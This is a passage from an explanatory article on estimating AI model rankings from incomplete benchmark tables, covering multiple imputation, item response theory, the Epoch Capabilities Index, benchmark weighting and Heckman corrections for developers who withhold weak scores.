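Here m is the number of copies, and the extra 1/m allows for having made only a few. The variance within a copy reflects measurement noise, such as luck in which questions a test includes. In the example the published scores are exact, so this part is zero. The variance between the five averages is 3.7, and multiplying it by 1 + 1/5 gives 4.4. The standard error of B's average is the square root of that, or 2.1 points.

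When a model lacks several scores, the analyst should draw them jointly rather than independently. If D is better than its results on W and X suggest, it would probably do better than predicted on both Y and Z. With a standard deviation of 8.2 for each of D's two missing scores, D overtakes C in about 5% of the copies if the errors are independent and about 12% if they always rise and fall together.

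The draws should also reflect uncertainty about the pattern. The average on Z comes from only two models, and a different pair might have given a different average. A common approach is to refit the prediction on a slightly different sample of models for each copy. BenchPress's intervals show how much this uncertainty can matter. For tests with at least 30 scores, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores. The intervals meant to contain 80% of the true scores were 32 points wide with five known scores and 23 points wide with 20.

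The best-known software for multiple imputation is MICE, which predicts each column in turn from all the others and repeats the cycle. This suits a survey with thousands of respondents and a few dozen questions, but the filtered May table has 84 models and 133 benchmarks. An ordinary regression of one benchmark on all the others would therefore have more coefficients than models. An analyst would have to restrict the regressions or draw the missing scores from a low-rank model.

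Standard multiple imputation assumes that scores are missing at random. The analyst estimated the centre and spread of the draws for B from published scores, so only about 5% of the draws would be 35 or lower. If developers mostly withhold disappointing results, true scores will fall in that range much more often. Making a thousand imputed copies of the data instead of five would estimate the 5% more precisely, but the draws would still be centred on 48.3.

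## How does item response theory compare models that took different tests?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and the difficulty of tests on one scale. It comes from education, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. IRT estimates each AI model's ability from its available scores, allowing for how hard those tests were, so missing scores don't need to be filled in.

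In the four-model example, D ranked ahead of C because its average of 60 came only from W and X, the two easy tests. Comparing D with A and C on those tests corrects for this. A and C together averaged 70 on W and X and 60 across all four tests. D scored 10 points below them on W and X, so its estimated level is 60 − 10 = 50, which is correct. B's estimate is still 63.3, the same as with a predicted score for Z, because the comparison doesn't account for the decision to withhold Z.

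### Ability, difficulty and slope

Plain subtraction works for D because the example's scores follow a straight-line rule. Real percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, so IRT uses an S-shaped curve instead. The two-parameter logistic model is a standard version:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The two parameters are the test's difficulty and its slope. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as ability increases. In classical IRT, each "test" is a single question, and the formula gives the probability of a correct answer. Public tables rarely include answers to individual questions, so AI benchmark analysts often apply the formula to a model's overall score on each benchmark.

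Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which has models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, the set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. These are the expected scores:

| Ability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To go from a score to an ability, we can turn the formula round:

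ability = difficulty + log(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope

A score of 59% on WeirdML gives an ability estimate of 145.4 + 0.36 ÷ 0.08, and a score of 72% on ARC-AGI gives 145.4 + 0.94 ÷ 0.21. Both come to about 150. If one model had published only the first score and another only the second, the averages of their reported scores would differ by 13 points, even though both scores indicate the same ability.

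A steep slope makes a benchmark informative over a narrow range of ability. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points of ability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with abilities near 145 well, but models far above 145 all score close to 100%, and those far below it score close to 0%.

### Linking tests that no model has in common

IRT can also compare models that share no tests, as long as other models connect them. Suppose three models have these scores, and every test has a slope of 1:

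| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Reported-only average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 73% | – | – | 73% |
| L | 88% | 50% | – | 69% |
| M | – | 73% | 27% | 50% |

K and M share no test, and no model took both test 1 and test 3. But we can work out from each score how far the model's ability is above or below the test's difficulty. On this curve, a score of 88% means the model's ability is 2 units above the test's difficulty, 73% means 1 unit above, 50% means equal to it, and 27% means 1 unit below.

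If the difficulty of test 1 is set at 0, K's ability is 1 and L's is 2. L scored 50% on test 2, so that test's difficulty must also be 2. M is 1 unit above test 2, at 3, and its score of 27% on test 3 puts that test's difficulty at 4. From highest ability to lowest, the models rank M, L, K, the reverse of their order by average score. The fit also predicts that K, which is 3 units below test 3, would score about 5% on it.

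Five scores are just enough here because the slopes are known. If the slopes were unknown too, there would be seven values to find. Real fits have far more scores than unknowns, and no set of values matches every score exactly, so a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores overall.

Putting test 1 at 0 was arbitrary, but every fit needs some choice of this kind. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we halve them all and double the slopes. An ability of 3 therefore has meaning only relative to the other values in the same fit.

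### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known system of this kind for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scored 150 and Grok 4 scored 147. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with researchers and funding from Google DeepMind. The paper fitted the formula to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It left out models with three or fewer scores.

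The 2025 version used least squares, which finds the values that minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discouraged extreme values. To fix the scale, the paper gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4 was at 1.60 and GPT-5 was at 2.65.

One check compared these abilities with METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete, based on the time it takes people. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while scores on GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%. This was useful evidence because the time horizons were not used in the fit. Epoch has since added them to the index, so the same check would now be partly circular.

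Today's index keeps the formula but uses a Bayesian fit. A computer draws thousands of plausible sets of values instead of finding a single best set, and sets that fit the scores better are drawn more often. A model's published index is the average of its draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those draws, so under the statistical model, the true value has a 90% chance of being inside.

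The fit also needs an assumption about how much real scores differ from the curve. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1, and estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. The noise shrinks towards the ends of the scale. If scores on a benchmark typically differ from the curve by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, they differ by 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Noisier benchmarks have less influence on a model's index.

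Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set at 130, and GPT-5, set at 150, now define the scale. These two have no credible intervals, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. GPT-5 is at 150 by definition, but its scores on individual benchmarks can still differ from the curve's predictions. The curve predicts 72% on ARC-AGI for a model at 150, but GPT-5 scored 66% on the first version, which OpenAI left out of the model's launch.

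The index includes a model only if at least four of its rescaled scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of ability. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to about 0.2 index points, but going from 98% to 99% corresponds to more than 3, so a single lucky answer could change a model's index value a lot. Once a model qualifies, the index uses all its scores, including those near 0% and 100%.

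### Where the scores come from

For most benchmarks, Epoch AI uses scores from its own runs or outside leaderboards rather than scores that developers choose to publish. As of September 2026, its *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, took 32 from outside leaderboards, and used developers' reports for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag.

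Epoch AI's *FAQ* accepts that developers' scores might be cherry-picked and that relying on them alone could bias the index. It responds that Epoch's own evaluations and independent leaderboards report results whatever they turn out to be. This is a good answer for recent models, whose developers have little to gain from a flattering score on HellaSwag. But the protection comes from the choice of data, not the formula, so a website that fitted the same curve to scores from release announcements would lack it.

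Epoch also has to make the scores comparable before fitting. Guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch rescales the scores to make 25% count as zero, and a raw 70% becomes 60%. It corrects for known mistakes in a benchmark too. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the questions in its first three tiers, so the highest achievable score is 57%, and a raw 40% becomes about 70%.

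When a model has several results on one benchmark, from different amounts of thinking time or different hosting services, Epoch keeps the highest because it aims to measure what each model can do at its best. But as with hidden model versions, picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates quality. If a model had five equally good settings on WeirdML, with independent noise of 3 points each, its highest score would be about 3.5 points too high on average. Near the middle of the curve, that would raise the ability implied by WeirdML alone by about 1.7 index points.

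### How much better is it than averaging?

In the simulations that Jung Min Kang ran for *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, IRT nearly always recovered the true order. Kang invented abilities and difficulties for four fields, generated results from them, and compared each method's ranking with the true one. These are the rank correlations, averaged over 20 runs:

| Simulated field | Cells filled | Reported-only average | IRT |
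|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Self-driving systems | 60% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Security products | 67% | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The security simulation had eight products and six kinds of attack, from simple port scans to hacking by governments. One weak product faced only the three easiest attacks, while the best product faced only the four hardest. Averaging ranked the third-best product first and the second-best fifth, while IRT ranked all eight correctly. In the larger set of simulations where the correlation for averages fell as low as 0.24, the correlation for IRT never fell below 0.99.

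These results are close to a best case for IRT. Kang generated the data from the two-parameter formula, so each system had a single ability and no particular strengths or weaknesses. Each filled cell in the security simulation summarised 500 trials, so chance had little effect on the scores. The gaps depended on the difficulty of the tests and never on how a system had done, so they were all like D's gap rather than B's. Kang acknowledges this design and warns that other kinds of missing data may still bias the estimates.

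The advantage looks much smaller on real data. *Balance of Benchmarks* collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, a fill rate of 10.3%. It hid whole families of related benchmarks, ranked the models from the rest, and checked how well each ranking matched the order on the hidden benchmarks. These are the results of its broader test, on 120 hidden benchmarks:

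| Method | Average rank correlation with hidden benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | 0.765 |
| IRT-style curves | 0.799 |
| Straight line for each benchmark | 0.815 |

The average did fairly well partly because standardising a benchmark's scores already removes much of the effect of its difficulty, so a raw average would probably have done worse. The straight-line method gives each benchmark its own starting level and rate of increase with ability, but no S-shaped curve. Its lead over IRT was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit may come from accounting for difficulty rather than from the exact shape of the curve.

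The same experiment is evidence against discarding scores. When the IRT-style method used all available benchmarks instead of a curated set of ten, its correlation rose by 0.034. Some of that gain may be due to inconsistent data. Without the 38 benchmarks whose scores came from conflicting test settings, the gain for the paper's own weighted version of the method fell from 0.036 to 0.024 and was no longer significant.

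### Is one number enough?

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it treats a model that is good at coding and poor at vision as mediocre at both. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low index even if they are very capable in their own field. But if the only public results for a specialised coding model are from coding benchmarks, its index can be too high, as with Plackett–Luce.

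Benchmarks rank models more similarly than one might expect, which is the case for combining their results into a single number. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. But some of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, which is little evidence that the tests would rank two models from the same month in the same order.

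Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for differences between models that a single number misses. One general dimension accounted for about half of the variation in scores. A second, only borderline significant, distinguished models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics from the rest. The five highest-scoring models on this second dimension were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Before the analysis, Epoch filled in missing scores by copying from similar models, which could have strengthened or weakened either pattern. BenchPress, described earlier, also worked best with two factors in addition to each model's overall level.

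The index's own prediction errors show a similar split. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

The general dimension might reflect one underlying ability, or developers might be improving many unrelated skills at the same time because customers want all of them. Both explanations would produce similar tables, but they have different consequences for estimating a missing score. If developers improve each skill separately, a developer could neglect one skill while improving the others, and the model's results on other tests would not reveal it.

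Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tested how well different structures predicted individual answers they had held back. They used answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covered six benchmarks. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Structure | Accuracy on held-back answers |
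|---|---|
| One general ability | 0.90 |
| Six unrelated abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| One general ability plus one for each benchmark | 0.95 |
| Six related abilities | 0.73 |

One general ability does well, but adding a separate part for each benchmark does better. The six unrelated abilities do just as well here because every model had answers on every benchmark. If a model had skipped one, they would be useless for estimating its ability there, because its results on the other five would be irrelevant. The general part could still be estimated from those five, but the part specific to the missing benchmark would stay unknown.

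Hardy and colleagues also found that answers to some questions were more correlated than any of these structures could explain. A model that gets one of these questions right is more likely to get the others right than its abilities suggest. A thousand such questions contain less information than a thousand independent ones, so an IRT fit to individual answers can look more certain than it should.

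One reply is to give each model several abilities, which statisticians call multidimensional IRT. With two, the formula might become:

expected score = logistic(coding weight × coding ability + vision weight × vision ability − difficulty)

Here "logistic" means the same S-shaped curve. A programming test would have a high coding weight and a low vision weight, and a model could be high on one ability and low on the other. But estimating several abilities requires more scores per model. Epoch includes models with as few as four usable scores. If each of those models had four abilities, the fit could usually match its four scores exactly, leaving no scores to check the result against. When most of the table is empty, very different sets of abilities can also explain the published scores equally well, so the analyst has to choose between them using outside assumptions.

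Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability using only the benchmarks in that domain. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160, but less well on other tasks. For cybersecurity, Epoch ran a new fit with 34 extra benchmarks because the general index contains hardly any in that domain.

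These indices need only two benchmarks in a domain, so one unusual result can change them a lot. They also can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the main index.

Assuming a single ability is even harder to justify for safety tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies IRT to them, but notes that different safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm and don't measure one shared competence. A model that refuses to help with weapons may still give poor answers to someone in a mental health crisis, but the formula would combine the two results into one number.

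### When the same test counts twice

Epoch's method treats each benchmark as one piece of evidence, however many questions it has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would therefore roughly double its weight without adding any new data. The paper suggests avoiding this by using results for individual questions, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

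The problem also arises without deliberate splitting. There are many similar tests of competition mathematics and of programming, and each new one gives the skill it measures more influence on the result. A developer could exploit this by publishing scores on five similar tests that suit its model.

As a remedy, *Balance of Benchmarks* proposes giving less weight to benchmarks that resemble others. It uses a language model to turn each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, then compares the lists to measure how similar the descriptions are. A benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every benchmark in the table, including itself. A benchmark unlike any other gets a weight of 1, and five identical ones get 1/5 each.

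The paper tested this by adding four exact copies of a benchmark to the table and measuring how far the models' ranks moved, repeating the test for eight benchmarks. The copies contained no new information, so ideally the ranks would not have moved. Models moved by 1.95 places on average when all benchmarks had equal weight and by 0.63 with the new weights. Ranks based on the average of standardised scores moved by 5.9 places.

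The remedy made the problem worse when models had scores on only some of the copies. Suppose a benchmark and its four copies each have a weight of 1/5. The test then has a total weight of 1 for a model with scores on all five, but only 1/5 for a model with a score on just the original. When a quarter of the models that had taken the original also had scores on the copies, ranks moved by 0.76 places with the new weights and by 0.68 with equal ones.

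This is common in real tables. For a typical benchmark in the collection, only 36% of the models with a score on it also had a score on the benchmark with the most similar description. The paper therefore added a second version, which calculates the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks that model has reported. In the case above, the original now gets a weight of 1 for the model that has only the original. Movement at quarter coverage fell to 0.15 places, and the second version did better than equal weights in all 88 tests of this kind.

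Calculating weights for each model also helped in a more natural case, where outside organisations had rerun 13 of the benchmarks. Adding their results as separate columns raised those benchmarks' share of the total weight from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weighting, but only from 33.7% to 35.9% under the per-model weights.

Neither version clearly improved predictions of hidden benchmarks. The first changed the correlation by about 0.002 in either direction, depending on the test. The weights make a ranking harder to distort with repeated tests, but the evidence doesn't show that they make it more accurate. They also depend on benchmark descriptions, so two benchmarks that test the same skill but are described differently would both keep full weight.

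### When few models connect the tests

In the example with K, L and M, the comparison between K and M depended on L, the only model that took both test 1 and test 2. Suppose L is unusually good at test 2 and scores 60% instead of 50%. The estimated difficulty of test 2 then falls from 2 to 1.6, which lowers M's estimated ability from 3 to 2.6 and the difficulty of test 3 from 4 to 3.6. M's lead over K shrinks by a fifth even though M's own scores haven't changed, and there is no sign of a mistake in the table.

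More shared models reduce this error, because their strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out. If those strengths and weaknesses are independent across models, 16 linking models leave a quarter of the error that one does. A longer chain increases the error, and a chain of four equally uncertain links has twice the error of a single link. An error in a link also shifts all the models beyond it together. If ten models were connected to the rest of the table only through L, they could be in the right order among themselves but all too high or too low compared with the others. Without any link, IRT cannot compare the two groups.

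New and very hard benchmarks are weakly connected to other benchmarks even when many models take them. If every model scores between 0% and 3%, we can tell that the test is hard but not how hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says that its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. The estimates should improve when stronger models get some of the questions right.

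Private tests can have the same problem. The notes page *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic built its own version of the index, using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's values can't be compared directly with Epoch's, even though both use the same method.

The fit estimates everything together, so new results can strengthen or correct a link and change the index values of models that nobody has retested. Epoch AI warns of these shifts but describes them as slight. Comparisons between two models are therefore more reliable when both values come from the same version of the index, particularly if they are only a point or two apart.

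## Can the decision to withhold a score be modelled?

Item response theory corrects D's estimate but leaves B's at 63.3, although B's true mean is 60. The fit uses only the published scores and treats the blanks as uninformative. Whether that is safe depends on why the scores are missing. We can work out when it is safe by writing down the probability of the whole public table, including its blanks.

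Let θ stand for the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties, and ψ for whatever determines which scores developers report. Outsiders don't know the unseen scores, so the analyst adds up the probabilities over every value those scores could have:

L(θ, ψ) = ∫ P(seen, unseen | θ) × P(gaps | seen, unseen, ψ) d(unseen)

The first factor is the probability of the scores. The second is the probability that developers would leave exactly these gaps, given the scores. The result, L, is called the likelihood, and fitting means finding the θ and ψ that make it largest.

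Now suppose the gaps don't depend on the unseen scores. The second factor is then the same whatever those scores are, so it can move outside the integral. What remains inside adds up to the probability of the seen scores alone:

L(θ, ψ) = P(gaps | seen, ψ) × P(seen | θ)

The abilities appear only in the last factor, so the analyst can estimate them without modelling the reporting. Statisticians call such gaps ignorable. Rubin, who worked out this condition, also required ψ to be distinct from θ, so that knowing how developers report would reveal nothing about ability. If only the developers of weak models had small budgets, for example, D's gaps would be evidence about D's ability, and dropping the first factor would discard that evidence.

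D's missing scores meet the main condition. Suppose its developer had a 90% chance of skipping Y and Z because of their price. This multiplies the likelihood of every ability D might have by 0.9, so the best-fitting ability stays the same.

B's missing score doesn't meet this condition. The 3.3-point error equals the mean of B's published residuals, because hiding the −10 leaves three residuals that sum to +10. The error would remain even if we knew the exact offset for each test's difficulty.

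### If we knew the developer's rule

Suppose an insider reveals that B's developer publishes a score on Z only if it is at least 40. The blank then means that B scored below 40, so the likelihood is multiplied by the probability of such a score. If residuals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 points, that probability is about 8% for a model with an ability of 63.3 and about 20% for one with an ability of 60. The blank is therefore evidence for a lower ability, and combining it with the three published scores gives an estimate of 60.4.

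Other rules give other estimates:

| Assumed reason for the blank on Z | B's estimated ability |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the score | 63.3 |
| Developer hides scores below 50 | 62.3 |
| Developer hides scores below 40 | 60.4 |
| Developer hides scores below 30 | 58.2 |

The public table is the same in all four cases, but the estimates differ by as much as A's true lead over B.

### Heckman's two equations

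Economists have a method for estimating the rule from the data. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, applied it to women's work, where wages are known only for women who have jobs. For benchmarks, the two equations would be:

tendency to publish = known influences + u

score = ability + offset + residual

The developer publishes the score when the tendency is above zero. The known influences might include the test's popularity and the developer's past habits, while u covers everything else that affects the decision. The analyst can ignore the gaps if ρ, the correlation between u and the residual, is zero. If ρ is positive, the developer is more likely to publish surprisingly good scores, so the published scores are too high on average.

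How much too high depends on how selective the reporting is. If developers publish 90% of scores in similar cases, the fact that a score appeared tells us little about u. If they publish only 10%, u must usually have been large. The inverse Mills ratio measures this: it is the average of u among the published scores, in standard deviations. For a normal distribution, it is the height of the bell curve at the publication threshold divided by the share of scores published. The average published score is then:

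ability + offset + ρ × (standard deviation of the residuals) × (inverse Mills ratio)

Here are the results when ρ is 0.5 and the residuals have a standard deviation of 6 points:

| Chance of publication | Inverse Mills ratio | Published scores too high by | Unpublished scores too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 5.3 | 0.6 |

A missing score is therefore much stronger evidence of a poor result on a benchmark that nearly everyone reports than on one that hardly anyone reports. This holds on average, but a particular missing score could still be high.

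Heckman's original procedure has two steps. The first uses all the cells, filled and empty, to estimate each score's chance of publication. The second converts those chances into inverse Mills ratios and adds them as a predictor in a regression on the published scores. The coefficient on this predictor estimates ρ times the standard deviation of the residuals. Leaving this term out of the final prediction gives the score one would expect without selective reporting.

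The alternative is to fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood. This is statistically more efficient if the assumptions hold, but it was once expensive. *Sample Selection Models in R* (Toomet and Henningsen, 2008) cites a 1976 comparison in which the two-step calculation cost $15 and the joint calculation cost $700.

### Why the model needs an instrument

An instrument is something that affects whether a score is reported but not what the score is. Suppose a sponsor gives randomly chosen developers a free run of a test. These developers publish 90% of their scores and the others publish 50%. Because the choice was random, the two groups' models are equally able on average, but their published scores average 60.6 and 62.4 respectively.

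Apart from chance, only selective reporting can explain the 1.8-point difference. The two groups' inverse Mills ratios differ by 0.6, so each unit of the ratio adds 3 points to a group's published average. The winners' ratio is 0.2, so their published average is 0.6 points too high, and the true average is 60.

Without an instrument, the same variables predict both whether a score is reported and what it is. If developers of weaker models report less often, the inverse Mills ratio is a curved function of ability alone. When the published scores of weak models are higher than a straight line predicts, the cause could then be selective reporting or a curved relationship between ability and score. The analyst can separate these explanations only by assuming the shapes of the equations, and can't check those assumptions against unpublished scores.

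Toomet and Henningsen show how much precision is lost without an instrument. They simulated 500 observations with a true correlation of −0.7. The model's estimate was −0.54 with an instrument (standard error 0.15) and −0.13 without one (standard error 0.73). The second standard error is so large that every possible correlation remains plausible.

The model can also work without an instrument if some observations are almost certain to appear, since those are nearly free of selection. When Toomet and Henningsen widened the range of their predictor to create such observations, the standard error fell to 0.09. Benchmark tables probably have few cells that are almost certain to be filled. Even AIME 2025, the most common benchmark in Baack and colleagues' dataset, appeared in fewer than half of the releases.

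If the correction term is too closely related to the other predictors, using it can give worse estimates than making no correction. Puhani (2000) recommends checking for this first in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*. If the problem is serious, ordinary regression on the observed cases is the most robust of the simple methods.

### How well the correction works

In July 2026, Gunner Levi Howe's *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* tested a modern version of Heckman's model. Howe generated 2,000 data points along a curve and hid about half of them. Points at one end of the curve were much more likely to be hidden, and unobserved factors that influenced each point's value also affected whether it was hidden. Each method used five separately trained neural networks to learn the curve from the remaining points and give intervals meant to contain 90% of the true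 values.

These are the shares of true values that fell inside the intervals in the region where most points were missing, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two error terms:

| Method | With an instrument | Without an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Heckman, two steps | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Heckman, joint fit | 89.1% | 84.7% |

With an instrument, both versions covered close to the intended 90% of the true values, and the two-step version's average error was almost zero. The two-step version covered less than half of the true values when it had no instrument.

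An analyst who checked only the joint fit's coverage, 84.7%, would wrongly think the correction had worked. The fit's five networks disagreed widely, which made the intervals wide enough to contain most true values. But the average prediction error was 0.58, more than the standard deviation of the noise, and the estimated correlation was 0.14 instead of 0.9.

Howe also tried importance weighting, which Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun used for uneven pairings on arenas. It gives more weight to the kinds of points that rarely appear. In Howe's experiment it covered only 43.1% of the true values, even with the exact probability that each point would appear. The few points that survived in the sparse region were unusually favourable, and weighting increased their influence. Weighting can correct for having too few results on hard tests, but not for developers publishing only their good results.

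The joint fit could also fail because the network was flexible enough to fit the biased data itself, which left nothing for the correction to explain. In one trial with a true correlation of 0.8, the estimate fell to 0.16. Howe prevented this by fixing the correlation at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 rounds of training. Models of benchmark scores with several abilities or factors might have the same problem, since they too could absorb the effect of selective reporting.

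Howe also tested the two-step correction on real data about house prices and wine quality, hiding half the rows by a known rule and again supplying an instrument. In the regions with the most missing rows, the correction reduced calibration error from 0.20 to 0.05 for houses and from 0.22 to 0.14 for wine. This shows that the method can cope with data that don't follow its assumptions exactly, but an analyst of benchmark scores has no ready-made instrument.

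### Benchmark tables without an instrument

Howe then applied the model to Papers with Code, a website that collected results from machine-learning papers until it closed in 2025. For each task, such as machine translation, the analysis used the eight datasets with the most reported results. The model predicted both each score and whether anyone had reported it, based on the dataset and how well the same method had done on other datasets.

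There was no instrument, which probably explains why the estimates contradicted one another and most of the fits ended at a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. A developer who published every score above a fixed cutoff, and no others, could in principle produce a correlation of 1. The fits can't show whether reporting was that strict or the data were too weak to estimate the correlation. Howe presents them as a warning, not as a measurement of selective reporting.

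The paper names two possible instruments, conference and journal page limits and dataset release dates, but tests neither. Toomet and Henningsen warn that the two requirements for an instrument tend to conflict, because variables that strongly affect selection often also affect the outcome.

**Page limits** can affect which scores a paper reports, and they seem unlikely to change the scores themselves. But authors choose where to submit, and those with strong results may aim for particular venues, so page limits may still be related to scores. Authors can also often move extra results to an appendix, which weakens the effect on reporting. Page limits are hardly relevant to commercial models, since a company's release announcement doesn't have one.

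**Release dates** have a much stronger effect on reporting. A developer can't report a score on a test that doesn't exist yet, and may not have time to run one that came out last week. The useful quantity is the time between the test's release and the model's. The test's release date alone can't serve as an instrument, because it is the same for every model and the test's difficulty already accounts for anything that all models share.

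That interval probably affects scores too. If a test came out a year before the model, its questions may have leaked into the training data, or the developer may have trained for that kind of task. Either would raise the model's residual on older tests. An analyst could reduce the problem by using only tests released shortly before the model, too late to influence training. This would leave few scores, and developers might still run a new test sooner when they expected to do well on it.

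A lottery for free test runs, as in the example above, would be a better instrument because chance would decide who got one. But a sponsor would have to pay for the runs and let developers keep the results private, which would be odd for a sponsor of public testing.

### Could a habit of skipping explain the gaps?

Educational testers have a similar problem with students who skip questions. Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, gave each person a second hidden trait besides ability, which describes how willing the person is to answer:

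chance of a correct answer = logistic(ability − difficulty)

chance of answering at all = logistic(willingness − how often people skip the question)

The model also estimates the correlation between ability and willingness. If weaker students tend to skip more, a student's skipped questions are evidence of lower ability. The model needs no instrument because it assumes that, given a student's ability and willingness, whether they skip a question doesn't depend on whether they would have answered it correctly.

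This works well when the assumption holds. Glas and Pimentel (2006), in *Modeling nonignorable missing data processes in item calibration*, found in simulations that modelling the gaps largely removed the errors they caused. Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, then tested what happens when it fails. They simulated 3,000 students answering 32 questions, with about 30% of the answers missing. These are the errors in the students' average ability, in standard deviations of ability:

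| Why answers are missing | Score gaps as wrong | Ignore gaps | Model willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Willingness to answer | −0.93 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Wrong answers skipped three times as often as right ones | −0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Only wrong answers skipped | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

When students skipped only questions they would have got wrong, adding the extra trait to the model removed almost none of the error. The fitted model had a strong link between low ability and skipping, which was a sign of a problem but did not identify its cause. Pohl and Becker found no useful difference in fit between data with gaps caused by willingness and data with gaps caused by wrong answers.

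A more general model, named after Robert Mislevy and Pao-Kuei Wu, adds a term for whether the student would have answered correctly:

chance of answering = logistic(willingness − how often people skip the question + effect of knowing the answer)

If the effect is zero, this is Holman and Glas's willingness model. If the effect is very large, students skip only questions they would have got wrong. *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) fitted these models to the mathematics results of 167,092 students in 45 countries from PISA 2018, an international school test. Counting skipped questions as wrong fitted the data better than the willingness model in 35 countries, but the general model fitted best in 44.

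In the median country, knowing the answer multiplied the odds of responding by about 14 on questions that required a written answer, but by only 1.6 on multiple-choice questions, where students can guess. Country rankings also depended on how Robitzsch handled the missing answers, with Ireland placing anywhere from 15th to 23rd.

It is less clear how far to trust the estimated effect, since nobody knows what the students would have answered. In Robitzsch's simulations, the general model recovered average ability almost perfectly, but the data were generated with that same model. Pohl and Becker treat the effect as an assumption the analyst has to make, so the model is useful mainly for trying out different values of the effect. PISA also had about 3,700 students per country, while the filtered May matrix has only 84 models.

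Developers have reporting habits, and the large ones release enough models for an analyst to study theirs. A willingness trait could help if developers who publish few results also tend to have weaker models. But in the four-model example, it would identify the wrong developer as less willing to report. B's developer published three scores out of four and D's published only two, yet B's developer was the one that hid a bad result.

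Assigning each developer a single level of willingness to report scores also describes real reporting poorly, because developers differ in which tests they report as well as in how many. A break in a developer's usual pattern may be more informative, as when OpenAI left ARC-AGI out of GPT-5's launch. An analyst could use a developer's previous releases to estimate how likely it is to report each test, and treat an unexpected omission as a reason to lower the estimate of the missing score.

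To know how far to lower it, the analyst needs cases where the missing score later became public, and outside testing supplies some. Epoch AI runs 13 benchmarks itself, so an analyst could compare the residuals of tested models whose developers reported the benchmark with those of tested models whose developers didn't. This would measure the effect of a bad score on reporting without an instrument. But the outside tester would have to choose models for reasons unrelated to their hidden scores. If it mostly tested models whose omissions looked suspicious, the comparison would exaggerate how much developers hide.

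## What can be concluded without knowing why scores are missing?

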